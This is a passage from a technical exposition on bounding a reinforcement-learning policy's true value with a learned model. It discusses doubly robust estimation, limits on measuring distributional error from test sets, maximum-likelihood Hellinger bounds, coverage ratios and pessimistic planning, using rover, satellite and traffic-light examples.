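The residuals add up to the real return minus the model's prediction at the start. For example, the rover earns 10 for making two crossings, and the model predicts a return of 1.6 at the start and 4 after the first crossing. If both crossings succeed, the residuals are 2.4 and 6, which add up to 10 − 1.6 = 8.4. If the second fails, they are 2.4 and −4, which add up to −1.6. If the first fails, the only residual is −1.6.

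An engineer who runs the policy to measure its value-relevant model error gets Ḡ − 1.6, and adding back the model's prediction of 1.6 gives Ḡ. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the width of the interval, so the model contributes nothing to the guarantee. The separate residuals can still help the engineer repair the model, because they show which crossings it gets wrong even when the errors partly cancel.

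The model helps if the starting states vary, because V̂₁(s₁) can predict part of the difference in return between them. The return minus the prediction may then vary less than the return itself. The engineer adds back the average prediction over many starting states, which gives a prediction-powered estimate with V̂₁(s₁) as the simulated score. Measuring value errors on the policy's own episodes is therefore direct testing with a baseline.

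The same holds for episodes from another policy. In each residual, we replace V̂_t(s_t) with the model's prediction for the action taken, then multiply the residual by the importance weight of the actions so far. Adding the weighted residuals to V̂₁(s₁) gives the doubly robust estimator. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) shows that this estimator is unbiased even if the model is wrong, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. A good model makes the residuals small, which reduces the effect of large weights. According to the paper, strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers use normal approximations, which lack the finite-sample guarantee.

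### Where a model is still needed

Direct testing requires many episodes when there are many policies. To bound the values of 1,000 rover policies at once, the union bound raises the number of episodes from 254 to 837 for each policy, or 837,000 in total. A model can score all the policies without any real episodes. The engineer can then run only the policy with the highest score for 254 new episodes, and the bound is valid because the engineer chose the policy before testing it.

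This works only if the model ranks the policies reasonably well. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) used a learned video predictor to score seven policies for a task in which an agent pushes a block into place. The scores differed from the results of 300 trials per policy by an average of 0.01, and the model predicted four frames in about 25 milliseconds. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes researchers comparing a video model's rankings of eight policy versions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. It also warns that when a second model judges whether a simulated attempt succeeded, the score contains the errors of both models.

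Ma and Zhao measured how far screening can reduce the number of true evaluations, though for neural network designs and not policies. They tested only the candidate that their model ranked highest out of 100. They needed 25 times fewer true evaluations than random search to find designs in the top 1%. With training and checking the model included, the reduction was 14-fold for a campaign of 100 designs. They also prove that a model can't reduce the number of true evaluations needed to certify the best entry in a fixed list of unrelated candidates, because each entry requires its own evidence.

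A model can also be used to estimate the value of policies that are too risky to run and too different from the old ones for importance weights to work. Any guarantee then depends on assumptions about the model. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) does this for problems in which an action affects only the immediate reward. It fits a simulator to old data and widens its confidence interval to allow for errors in the fit, so it needs no importance weights. The interval is valid only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the rewards meet certain conditions, such as following a known family of distributions.

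Rare events are the hardest case for direct testing. If losing the rover lowers the return by 1,000, the range of returns grows from 13 to about 1,013, and Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1.5 million episodes for a margin of 1. A better inequality could reduce this, but not below about 3,000 episodes even if no rover is ever lost, because a loss that occurs once in 1,000 episodes lowers the value by about 1 and could easily be missing from a smaller sample. Confirming that a failure happens less than once in a million episodes takes about three million episodes without a failure. Testers can use a simulator to produce dangerous situations far more often than they really occur, then reweight the results. Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have done this to assess self-driving policies, but that the guarantee can be biased if the simulator gets the real mix of situations wrong.

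## Can a test set measure distributional error?

The first approach needs the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, but a test set records only outcomes, and most long histories appear with just one outcome. These records can be used to measure how much reward a policy collected. The four approaches first differ on whether the records can also be used to measure how far Î is from I. The answer depends on the error measure and on how often histories repeat.

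### The entropy offset

After a history d, a model's expected log loss is the sum of two terms:

−Σ_y I(y | d) · ln Î(y | d) = H(I(· | d)) + KL(I(· | d) ‖ Î(· | d))

H is the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ_y I(y | d) · ln I(y | d). It measures how random the outcomes are, and training cannot reduce it. A perfect model would score H, but the value of H is unknown.

Suppose a model of the satellite has a log loss of 0.65 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on a test set so large that we can ignore sampling error. If the true odds of a plan are 70 to 30 after every history, the entropy is 0.611, so the KL divergence is about 0.04 and Pinsker's inequality limits the L1 error to about 0.28. If the satellite instead follows a fixed rule, the entropy is zero, so the KL divergence is the full 0.65 and the limit is about 1.14. The same log loss can therefore come from a fairly good model or a very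 poor one, depending on how random the satellite is.

The entropy of a discrete outcome is never negative, so the log loss is always a valid upper bound on the KL divergence, but it is rarely a useful one. For the six-step rover, Theorem 2 of Congeduti and colleagues is informative only if the L1 error is below 1/6. If the entropy is unknown, guaranteeing this through Pinsker's inequality requires a log loss below 0.014, which is possible only if the satellite's decisions are almost perfectly predictable.

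A better bound on the KL divergence requires a lower bound on the entropy. Any model's log loss gives an upper bound, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that lower bounds are hard to get when there are many possible outcomes. They consider lower bounds that are valid for every distribution and use only how many times each outcome repeats in the sample. With N samples, such a bound rarely exceeds a number of order ln N. For 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, it stays below about 23 nats at least 93% of the time.

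Suppose that 100 independent fair coin tosses affect the agent from outside. Their entropy is 69 nats, so a perfect model has a log loss of 69. But hardly any outcome occurs twice in the sample, so the sample looks the same whether there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely outcomes or only ten billion. The engineer therefore can't rule out the second case, in which the entropy would be 23 and the model's KL divergence would be 46.

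*Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) proves a similar result about classes of models. A held-out set gives an upper bound on the expected loss of one trained model, by Hoeffding's inequality. A lower bound on the best expected loss in the class is harder to get, because it has to hold for every model in the class. If the class can fit any M records perfectly, then a lower bound computed from n records, and valid with 95% probability in every environment, is above zero with probability at most 0.05 + n²/(2M). For n = 10,000 and M = ten billion, that limit is 5.5%. A bound that ignored the data and returned a large number 5% of the time, and zero otherwise, would also be valid and would be above zero almost as often.

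Differences in log loss avoid the problem. If two models face the same outcomes, the entropy cancels:

log loss of Î₁ − log loss of Î₂ = KL(I ‖ Î₁) − KL(I ‖ Î₂)

*Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (Li, Han and Jun, 2026) uses the special case in which the second model is the truth, so the difference in expected log loss is the first model's KL divergence. If one model has a log loss of 0.65 and another 0.62, the second model's KL divergence is lower by 0.03. The two divergences could be 0.04 and 0.01 if the entropy is 0.61, or 0.65 and 0.62 if the entropy is zero. An engineer can therefore use a test set to decide which model to keep, but not to measure how good that model is.

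This helps explain why Congeduti and colleagues found in experiments that test log loss correlated well with value loss. They compared versions of a network from successive stages of training on the same problem, so the entropy was the same for every version. Entropy can differ between problems, so a log loss of 0.65 on one and 0.3 on another would not show which model was closer to the truth.

### A score that rewards overconfidence

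Congeduti and colleagues also computed an L1 score. For each test record, they took the L1 distance between the model's prediction and a distribution that puts all its probability on the outcome that occurred. This distance is 2(1 − Î(y | d)), so its expected value after the history d is

2 · (1 − Σ_y I(y | d) · Î(y | d))

The score is an upper bound on the true L1 error, because the true distribution is the average of those one-outcome distributions and, by the triangle inequality, the distance to an average is at most the average distance. Unlike log loss, the score gives a bound in the units that Theorem 2 uses. But the bound is loosest for the best models. If the true odds of two plans are 70 to 30, a model that predicts those odds scores 0.84, although its error is 0. A model that always predicts the more likely plan with certainty scores 0.60, which equals its error.

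Statisticians call a score proper if no model has a better expected score than the true distribution. Log loss is proper, and so is the squared score, (y − q)², where q is the predicted probability of a plan and y is 1 if a plan came and 0 if not. The L1 score is improper. The table gives expected scores when the true probability of a plan is 0.7, and lower is better.

| Predicted probability | True L1 error | Log loss | Squared score | L1 score |
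|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.6 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Congeduti and colleagues found that the L1 score also correlated with value loss, and they suggest this could motivate training losses based on the L1 distance. But their networks were trained on log loss, which did not push them towards overconfidence. A network trained on the L1 score would learn to predict the more likely outcome with certainty. Li and colleagues describe the same defect in absolute loss, which leads a model to predict the median of the outcomes instead of their mean. For a yes-or-no outcome, the median is the more likely answer.

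The squared score also has an offset, the variance of the outcome, which is 0.21 here. No score computed from a single outcome can have the L1 error as its expected value. For a fixed prediction, the expected score is the average of the scores for "plan" and "no plan", weighted by their true probabilities, so it is a linear function of the true probability. The L1 error of a prediction of 0.6 is not linear, because it is zero when the true probability is 0.6 and positive on both sides of it. For the same reason, neither the KL divergence nor the squared error can be the expected value of such a score.

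### A fair coin and a fixed table

Even a method that looks at the whole test set at once can't get around this if no history repeats and the method makes no assumptions about the environment.

Suppose a traffic light switches at random while the engineers collect data, and the local history consists of its last 40 settings. There are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, equally likely histories. The model predicts whether a car arrives next and always gives a probability of 0.5. In one possible environment, a fair coin toss determines each time whether a car comes. In another, somebody tossed a coin in advance for each history and wrote the results in a table, which determines whether a car comes. The model's L1 error is 0 after every history in the first environment and 1 after every history in the second.

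With n test episodes and m equally likely histories, the probability that any history occurs twice is at most n²/(2m). For 100,000 episodes, this is less than half a percent. Unless a history repeats, both environments produce the same kind of data. Each episode gives the engineers a random history followed by the result of a coin toss they have not seen before, and they cannot tell whether the coin was tossed during the episode or years earlier.

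Any method that sometimes certifies an L1 error below 1 does so about as often in the second environment, averaged over all possible tables, as in the first. So there is at least one table for which it makes this false claim that often. If the method has to be right with probability 95% in every environment, it can certify the model in the coin environment at most about 5.5% of the time, even though the model is perfect there.

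*CHOIR* (2026), a paper on predicting how badly people are hurt in road crashes, uses this argument to show that no method can prove, without assumptions, that such outcomes are inherently hard to predict. Repeats can be very rare in such data, as the paper's 54,872 records of motorcyclists, each with 38 fields, contained 54,868 distinct combinations.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a more general result, closely related to one by Vovk and colleagues (2005). Suppose a method returns an interval for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome that is valid at 95% confidence in every environment. If no history has a positive probability of recurring, the interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. For a fair coin, Barber's formula gives an average width of at least 0.95, however large the sample. A method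 that ignored the data and returned the full interval [0, 1] 95% of the time and an empty interval otherwise would do equally well. The theorem applies even if the intervals need to be right only on average over new histories, a weaker requirement than the first approach's maximum over all histories.

Without further assumptions, the impossibility prevents an engineer from proving that a policy's value loss is small, but the engineer can still prove a lower bound on its value. Suppose the traffic controller earns 1 if it prepares correctly for what comes next, a car or an empty road. Any policy it could learn from the data earns about 0.5 in both environments, so the engineer can use held-out episodes to prove that its value is at least 0.49. The best possible policy earns 0.5 in the coin environment but 1 in the table environment, where it would use the table. The learned policy's value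 loss is therefore 0 in the coin environment and about 0.5 in the table environment, and the test data can't show which environment the controller is in.

For the same reason, one outcome per history is enough for the third approach when it averages signed errors for a fixed V̂. Each outcome gives an unbiased estimate of the error at its own history, so the average over many histories is also unbiased. The L1 error takes an absolute value at each history before averaging, which requires knowing the probabilities at that history.

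### Repeated histories and paired outcomes

If there are finitely many histories, each eventually recurs, and Weissman's inequality applies to the observed frequencies. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that assumption-free intervals then shrink to zero width as the sample grows. This result is of little practical help when the number of histories is very large, such as a trillion.

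Two independent outcomes after the same history are enough to tell the coin from the table. With the coin they agree half the time, and with the table they always agree. Let p be the true probability of a car, q the predicted one, and y₁ and y₂ the two outcomes, each 1 if a car came and 0 if not. Because the outcomes are independent,

E[(y₁ − q) · (y₂ − q)] = (p − q)²

The right-hand side is the model's squared error, with no offset. For q = 0.5, the product is always 0.25 in the table environment, which gives the correct error of 0.5. In the coin environment, the product is 0.25 and −0.25 equally often, so it averages to zero.

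If 10,000 such pairs, each from a randomly drawn history, give an observed average of zero, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average squared error is below about 0.006 at 95% confidence. The average L1 error is then at most about 0.16. Errors at some histories could still be large. With an average squared error of 0.006, the predicted probability could be off by 0.35 (a squared error of 0.12) at up to 5% of histories.

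Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use products like these to compute assumption-free intervals for yes-or-no outcomes. They also train networks to predict pairs of outcomes, with the first outcome given as input when the network predicts the second. If the first outcome improves the second prediction, the network had not learned the true probabilities. They tested these networks on images that had each been labelled by more than 50 people, so the true distribution of labels was nearly known. For comparison, they tested an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement engineers often use to estimate error. The ensemble of eight networks estimated a squared error of 0.014 on both the original task and a harder version, but its actual errors were 0.053 and 0.148. The better of the two pair-trained networks estimated 0.054 and 0.153, against actual errors of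 0.052 and 0.150.

Measuring distributional error with a test set requires a second outcome for the same input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of X-rays, where a second doctor can label the same scan, and contrasts them with health outcomes, which happen once per patient. The paper uses k labels per image to estimate how the true probabilities vary among images that the model doesn't distinguish. More labels per image make the estimate more detailed, but the number of samples required grows as the number of possible labels to the power k.

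An engineer can produce a pair by saving a simulator's state and running the next step twice. This works if the model's input is the full state, but it fails for influence models because the two runs share everything that the local history leaves out. Suppose that after some plan record the satellite's battery is equally likely to be high or low, and that the satellite sends a plan exactly when the battery is low, so the true influence is 0.5. Two runs from one saved state always agree, so the product formula would give an error of 0.5 for a model that is exactly right. For an influence model, a valid pair has to come from two separate episodes that happened to produce the same record.

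Repeated histories become common once n² is much larger than the number of possible histories. Lee and Barber (2021) prove in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that assumption-free intervals can't shrink if n² is much smaller than M, the number of histories that account for most of the probability. If n² is much larger than M, the best possible width is of order M^(1/4)/√n, which can be small even when n is less than M and so most histories never appear in the data. Their method estimates the error from the histories that occur at least twice and extends the estimate to the rest. This is valid because the guarantee holds only on average over new histories.

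However, the constants are so large that with a million equally likely histories, a million samples and a perfect model, the formula still gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 1, which is the whole possible range.

### Smoothness and grouping

The table environment is possible only if similar histories can have completely different outcomes. An engineer who assumes that similar histories have similar probabilities can pool the outcomes of such histories. Barber quotes the standard result that, if a history is described by k numbers and the probability changes at a limited rate as those numbers change, the achievable error is of the order of n^(−1/(2 + k)). Halving the error then takes 8 times as much data when k is 1, and 4,096 times as much when k is 10.

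The engineer also has to know how smooth the probabilities are. The data can't show this, because a smooth function and one with narrow spikes between the sampled histories produce similar samples. As Barber explains, an interval for the probability at one point can't stay valid for rough functions and also become as narrow as possible when the function is smooth. For plan records, it isn't clear which histories count as similar. If the satellite sends a plan whenever its battery falls below a threshold, one more plan in the record may change its next decision.

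Grouping is a cruder way to pool data. The engineer could keep only the number of plans sent, which has 21 possible values, instead of the full record of twenty steps, which has about a million. Except for very unusual counts, each group then has many samples, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a narrow interval. But the interval is for the average probability in the group, not the probability given a particular full record. *CHOIR* makes the same point about crash records: merging categories restores repeated observations but changes the quantity being studied.

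Calibration checks have this limitation too. A model is calibrated if, for example, the event occurs in 70% of the cases where it predicts 70%, and a test set can confirm this. Johnson and colleagues describe a calibrated model that predicts 50% heads for every coin, although half the coins are biased one way and half the other. They call the extra error the grouping loss and note that it has a feasible lower bound but is difficult to bound from above.

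A group's average also depends on how often each history in it occurs. If the histories include the agent's own actions, a new policy changes those frequencies, so the old intervals may no longer apply.

### A model class that contains the truth

The remaining assumption is that one of the candidate models is exactly right. Maximum likelihood, which picks the model with the lowest log loss on the training data, then comes with a guarantee in Hellinger distance. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is

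H²(p, q) = 1 − Σ_y √(p(y) · q(y))

The squared Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For the satellite with a true probability of 0.7 and a predicted one of 0.6, it is 0.0055.

Suppose there are K candidate models and n independent records, each consisting of a history d and one outcome y. For a candidate f, let g be its squared Hellinger distance from the true influence I, averaged over histories. The proof uses the ratio √(f(y | d)/I(y | d)), whose expected value for one record is 1 − g. The product of these ratios over n records has expected value (1 − g)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ng).

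Maximum likelihood can prefer f to the truth only if f gives the observed outcomes at least as high a probability, in which case the product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its expected value. So the probability of preferring f is at most e^(−ng). If g is more than ln(K/δ)/n, this is less than δ/K, and a union bound over the K candidates shows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

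average H²(I, Î) ≤ ln(K/δ)/n

The entropy doesn't appear because the proof compares each model with the truth on the same outcomes. The KL divergence has no similar guarantee, because the chosen model may give probability 0 to a rare outcome that never occurred in training. This makes the KL divergence infinite but hardly affects the Hellinger distance.

Since the L1 distance is at most √(8H²), the average L1 error is at most √(8 · ln(K/δ)/n). Suppose the satellite's designers tell us its rule except for two settings, each with 100 possible values. There are then 10,000 candidates. With 10,000 records, the average L1 error is at most about 0.1 at 95% confidence, even if no history repeats. Li and Jun (2025), in *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss*, prove a sharper bound on the error in a predicted probability. If the outcomes are nearly certain, this error shrinks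 almost in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

This limit uses no test set and depends only on the number of candidate models, the number of records and the assumption that the true model is among the candidates. Adding candidates makes that assumption more plausible but weakens the limit. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^(32,000,000) models. If each counts as a separate candidate, guaranteeing an average L1 error of at most 0.1 would require about 18 billion records. Treating nearly identical models as one can reduce the number of records required.

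If the true distribution is close to the model class but not in it, the guarantee can weaken sharply. Li and colleagues construct a problem with two candidate models whose predicted probabilities all lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The better model's probabilities are off by 0.01 on average. Even with unlimited data, minimizing log loss selects the other model, which is off by 0.05. If the better model's error is 0.0001, the selected model's error is 0.005, 50 times as large. When predictions can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, the selected model's error may not shrink at all as the better model's error goes to zero.

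A different training method keeps the error within three times that of the best model in the class, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. There is also a proof that no method that has to choose a model from the class can guarantee a factor below three. To calculate the bound, an engineer would need to know the best model's error, which they can't measure from single outcomes.

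## Is a small average error enough?

Theorem 2 of Congeduti and colleagues requires the largest error over all local histories, but models are trained and tested on their average error. For one fixed policy, a small average error is enough if it is taken over the histories that this policy reaches. Test episodes often come from a different policy, so their average can miss the errors that matter most.

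### Averaging over one policy's own episodes

The probability of a whole episode is a product. Each step contributes the policy's probability of its action, the influence probability I(y_t | d_t), and the local dynamics' probability of the next local state. The learned model gives the same episode a probability with the same factors, except that Î replaces I. If we divide one probability by the other, everything else cancels:

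ln(P / P̂) = Σ_t ln( I(y_t | d_t) / Î(y_t | d_t) )

Now we average both sides over the episodes that policy π produces in the true environment. The left side becomes the KL divergence between two distributions over whole episodes, and the right side becomes a sum of one-step divergences:

KL(P ‖ P̂) = Σ_t E_π[ KL(I(· | d_t) ‖ Î(· | d_t)) ]

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation between the two episode distributions is at most √(KL/2). Let B be the highest possible return minus the lowest. The average return can't differ by more than B times the total variation, so

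|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ B · √( ½ · Σ_t E_π[KL_t] )

where KL_t is the one-step divergence at step t.

Suppose the rover's model predicts 0.6 at all six steps when the true probability is 0.7. Each step adds 0.0216 to the sum, for a total of about 0.13. Returns lie between −3 and 10, so B is 13, and the predicted value is within 3.3 of the true one. For the same error, the value loss is at most 144 by Theorem 2.

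Rare histories also do much less damage. If one plan record occurs in one episode in 1,000 and the model is completely wrong after it, the value-difference identity shows that this adds at most 13 · 0.001 = 0.013 to the error in the predicted value. In Theorem 2, the same record raises the limit to 1,440. (The KL version is useless here if the model rules out something that can happen.)

For long episodes, the chain rule gives a tighter bound than adding up separate errors. Suppose an episode has h steps, each reward lies between 0 and R̄, and the average divergence per step is k. Applying Pinsker's inequality at every step and adding up the effects gives R̄ · h(h − 1)/2 · √(k/2). Using the chain rule to apply it once to the whole episode gives R̄ · h√h · √(k/2), which is about a fifth as large at 100 steps.

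In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) distinguish local losses, which average a model's error over the states a policy visits, from global losses, which cover the entire state space and are often infeasible to measure. They run a trained policy, fit a small discrete model to its episodes, and check the policy in that model with verification software. Because the episodes come from the policy being checked, the error is averaged over the states that policy visits.

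An average also takes relatively few samples to estimate. If rewards lie between −½ and ½, about 1,500 independent transitions give upper limits on the average reward error and the average transition error, each with a margin of 0.05, at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states. But the transition estimate is half the L1 score from the previous section, so for a satellite with odds of 70 to 30 it approaches 0.42 even if the model is perfect.

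### Data from a different policy

Suppose the test episodes come from an exploratory policy π_b. The coverage ratio of a history d at step t is

w_t(d) = P_π(d_t = d) / P_πb(d_t = d)

If we weight each test record by this ratio, we get the average for π. KL divergence is never negative, so if the ratio at step t never exceeds C_t, the average under π is at most C_t times the average under π_b. Therefore

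|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ B · √( ½ · Σ_t C_t · E_πb[KL_t] )

If π reaches a history that π_b never reaches, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives nothing.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example of how a planner can end up in such a gap. The old policy almost never takes an action that leads to a region where every reward is negative. Because the model has so little data from that region, it wrongly predicts a reward of 20 in part of it. This error hardly changes the average loss, but the best policy in the model goes there. If the old policy took the action in one episode in 1,000, the coverage ratio for a policy that always takes it would be 1,000.

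Two of the test problems that Congeduti and colleagues used show how much the ratio can vary. In one, nothing the rover does affects the satellite, so every rover policy produces the same distribution of plan records, and the ratio is exactly 1. The average error from any exploratory policy then holds for every policy, including the unknown best one. The value loss is at most the sum of the prediction errors for the chosen policy and the best one, or about 6.6 in the example above.

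In the other problem, two fire fighters protect a row of three houses. At each of four steps, both fire fighters choose which of the two houses next to them to go to. The first fire fighter sees only the first two houses and has to predict what the second one does and whether the third house is burning. The local history includes the first fire fighter's own actions because they help show what the second one did. For example, if the fire in the middle house goes out while the first fire fighter is at the end house, the second one must have been at the middle house.

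If the exploratory policy picks each of the two actions with probability ½, it produces any given sequence of t past actions with probability 1/2ᵗ. A policy that always follows that sequence has a coverage ratio of 2ᵗ, the same as its importance weight. Over the four steps, the ratios are 1, 2, 4 and 8. With an average divergence of 0.0216 at each step, weighting by these ratios raises the sum under the root from 4 · 0.0216 to 15 · 0.0216. Returns lie between −8 and 0, so the bound on the prediction error rises from 1.7 to 3.2.

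The bound loosens only a little over four steps, but over 20 steps the ratios add up to more than a million. The average divergence per step would then have to be below about two millionths for the bound to be informative.

In both cases we know the ratio from how the problem works, without estimating it. The third problem, a traffic light, is in between. The light affects which cars leave the intersection, and the history records those cars. The ratio can at most double with each past action, but it will usually be below that limit because different actions can lead to the same record.

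The average-error bound helps explain the correlation that Congeduti and colleagues found between test error and value loss. The rover's policy, for example, was close to optimal from the sixth training round onward, about when the test error levelled off. But the episodes had only four or six steps, so the experiments don't show what happens when the coverage ratio is large.

### Running the new policy

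The most direct remedy is to run the new policy and retrain the model on the results. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this loop in 2012. In each round, about half the new data come from the current policy and half from a fixed exploratory distribution, so the current policy's coverage ratio relative to that round's data is at most about 2. The engineer then refits the model to all the data so far and computes a new policy.

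This corrects the model where it is too optimistic, because the planner's next policy visits regions the model overrates and the new episodes reveal the mistake. The planner stays away from regions the model underrates, so only the exploratory half of the data can reveal those mistakes. A guarantee relative to the best policy therefore still depends on how well the exploratory data cover that policy.

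*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses optimism to explore. The agent sees no rewards and learns what to aim for from an expert's demonstrations. In each round, it keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, then follows the policy with the highest value under any of them. If that value is too high, the next episode provides evidence against the model. When the total reward is at most 1 and the candidates include the true model, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes needed depends on the variance of the return, with no separate factor for the horizon.

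If the engineer only wants to certify the final policy, testing it directly on new episodes is enough, so retraining is mainly a way to find a better policy.

### Predicting only a few steps ahead

In 2019, Janner, Fu and colleagues, in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a bound without a coverage ratio. Let ε_m be the model's average error in total variation under the old policy, at the worst time step. Let ε_π be the largest total variation between the old and new policies' action choices in any state. With rewards of size at most R and a discount factor γ,

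V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − 2γR(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4Rε_π/(1 − γ)

The two policies choose differently with probability at most ε_π at each step, so their paths separate gradually. The bound can therefore be finite even if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and both errors equal to 0.01, it subtracts 598 from a value that can't exceed 100.

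They then limited how far ahead the model predicts by using branched rollouts, which start from a state the old policy visited and follow the new policy in the model for k steps. Longer rollouts depend less on the old policy and more on the model. In their bound, an extra step reduces the part due to the old policy by at most 2Rε_π/(1 − γ), but adds at least twice that amount for model error. The bound is therefore best at k = 0, which means not using the model.

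Janner and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that the model's error grows as fast as the policy changes. They trained models on one policy's data and measured the error on later policies. The error grew, but more slowly when the model had more training data. If we replace ε_m + 2ε_π with the error under the new policy, ε_new, adding a step to a k-step rollout helps as long as γᵏ · ε_π is larger than ε_new. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_new = 0.09, the best rollout length is 11 steps.

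Short rollouts worked well in their experiments. Their method learned from less data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods. But they estimated the new policy's error by extrapolating from measurements, so the choice of k is based on evidence about typical models, not on a guarantee.

### Penalising what the data don't cover

Sometimes the engineer has only old data and can't run anything new. A common response is pessimism, which lowers the predicted value of any policy that relies on poorly known parts of the model. Suppose u(s, a) is a valid upper limit on the model's total variation error in each situation, and B now limits the range of the reward still to come. Assume also that the rewards are exact. The second version of the value-difference identity, which averages over the states the model visits, gives

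V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − B · Σ_t Ê_π[u(s_t, a_t)]

where Ê_π averages over episodes simulated in the model. The engineer can compute the right-hand side for any policy without real episodes, and then choose the policy for which it is highest.

If nobody has tried a route, we can always set u to 1. Suppose the model predicts a value of 10 for the rover on that route and B is 13. The penalised value is then at most −3, so the planner ranks the route below a well-known one with a predicted value of 6 and a penalty of 1.

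The chosen policy is worse than any other policy π by at most twice π's penalty, because V̂(π) can be too low by at most one penalty and we then subtract another. So the data need to cover only one good policy. Without the penalty, overestimating the value of any policy could lead the planner to choose it.

Pessimism still requires a valid u for each situation. For long histories that don't repeat, the only valid u available without further assumptions may be close to 1. Engineers often use the disagreement among an ensemble of networks instead, but in tests by Johnson and colleagues, an ensemble's estimate of its own error was several times too low.

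Methods for safe policy improvement aim to avoid making an existing policy worse. They apply pessimism through a confidence set of models, looking for the policy with the highest predicted value among those that do at least nearly as well as the old one in every model in the set. A 2019 variant by Laroche and colleagues changes the old policy only in situations with enough samples. Delgrange and colleagues object that the number of samples needed still grows with the number of states and actions. If the state is a video game's screen, most states will never appear in the data.

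### Changing the policy gradually

Delgrange and colleagues use average losses instead, and limit how far the new policy can move from the old one. In every state, the new policy can make each action at most c times as likely as the old policy did. After t steps the coverage ratio is at most cᵗ, while discounting weights that step by γᵗ. The product (cγ)ᵗ shrinks as t grows only if c is below 1/γ.

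Their proof uses the states that the old policy visits in the long run. Let Δ be the average gap between the new policy's true and predicted values over those states, and L the average one-step error, measured in value. Moving one step forward under the old policy leaves the distribution of states unchanged, so

Δ ≤ c · L + cγ · Δ

and therefore Δ ≤ L/(1/c − γ). To get from this average to the value at the start, they multiply by the average episode length and divide by γ. An episode of 100 steps spends about a hundredth of its time in the state where it restarts, so the gap there can be 100 times the average.

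The limit on c is strict. At γ = 0.99, one update can make an action at most about 1% more likely, and their theorem also limits how much less likely an action can become. Raising an action's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 takes more than 300 updates, each with new data.

The result guarantees that the true gain over the old policy is at least the predicted gain minus a term ζ, which grows with the average losses. A second version uses sample estimates. With γ = 0.9, c = 1.05, rewards between −1 and 1, and ten-step episodes, the proof requires about 560 million transitions to estimate ζ with a slack of 1 at 95% confidence. (The printed theorem puts one of the factors inside a logarithm, but the proof has it outside.) The offset described earlier, in the estimate of the transition loss, matters more. With the same settings and a perfect model of an environment where each outcome has odds of 70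 to 30, ζ would be about 2,400, though values can't exceed 10. So this version can be informative only if the environment is almost deterministic.

Delgrange and colleagues tested an algorithm based on this theory on 57 Atari games with added randomness. It scored higher overall than PPO, a widely used method that also discourages large policy changes. But the algorithm only discourages changes beyond the limit, and it improves the policy using real episodes. When they trained the policy on episodes simulated in the model, its median score was lower than those of both methods they compared it with. The experiments support gradual updates as a training method, but they don't test the guarantee.

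### When no candidate model is exactly right

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how errors build up in next-step prediction, where a model predicts each element of a sequence from the earlier ones. Language models learn this way, and so does the rover's predictor if every plan arrives, because it then predicts the next entry of the plan record from the previous ones.

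If the candidates include the true distribution, the error doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. The maximum-likelihood proof from the previous section still works when each record is a whole episode. With K candidates and n episodes, the squared Hellinger distance between the true and predicted episode distributions is at most ln(K/δ)/n, which doesn't contain h. The error in the predicted value is then at most B · √(2 · ln(K/δ)/n). For the rover, with 10,000 candidates and 10,000 episodes, this bound is about 0.64 for every policy, at 95% confidence.

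If the true model is not among the candidates, the error can again grow with the horizon h. Rohatgi and colleagues construct problems in which the best candidate has a squared error of ε² over whole sequences, but minimising log loss selects one whose squared error is of the order of h · ε², capped at a constant. Log loss adds up the errors at separate steps, and the model with the smaller sum can have the larger error over whole sequences.

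Suppose a satellite makes 100 decisions per episode. It sends each plan with probability 0.5 in 99% of episodes and with probability 0.9 in the other 1%. The start of the record shows which kind of episode it is. Model A always predicts 0.5. Model B correctly predicts 0.9 in the rare episodes but predicts 0.54 in the common ones. The average KL divergence per step is 0.0037 for A and 0.0032 for B, so B has the lower log loss.

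But A is exactly right in 99% of episodes, so its total variation distance from the truth over whole episodes is at most 0.01. B predicts an average of 54 plans in a common episode when the true average is 50, and its total variation distance is about 0.31. If the reward depends on whether more than 52 plans arrive, B's predicted value can be off by nearly a third of the range, while A's can be off by at most a hundredth.

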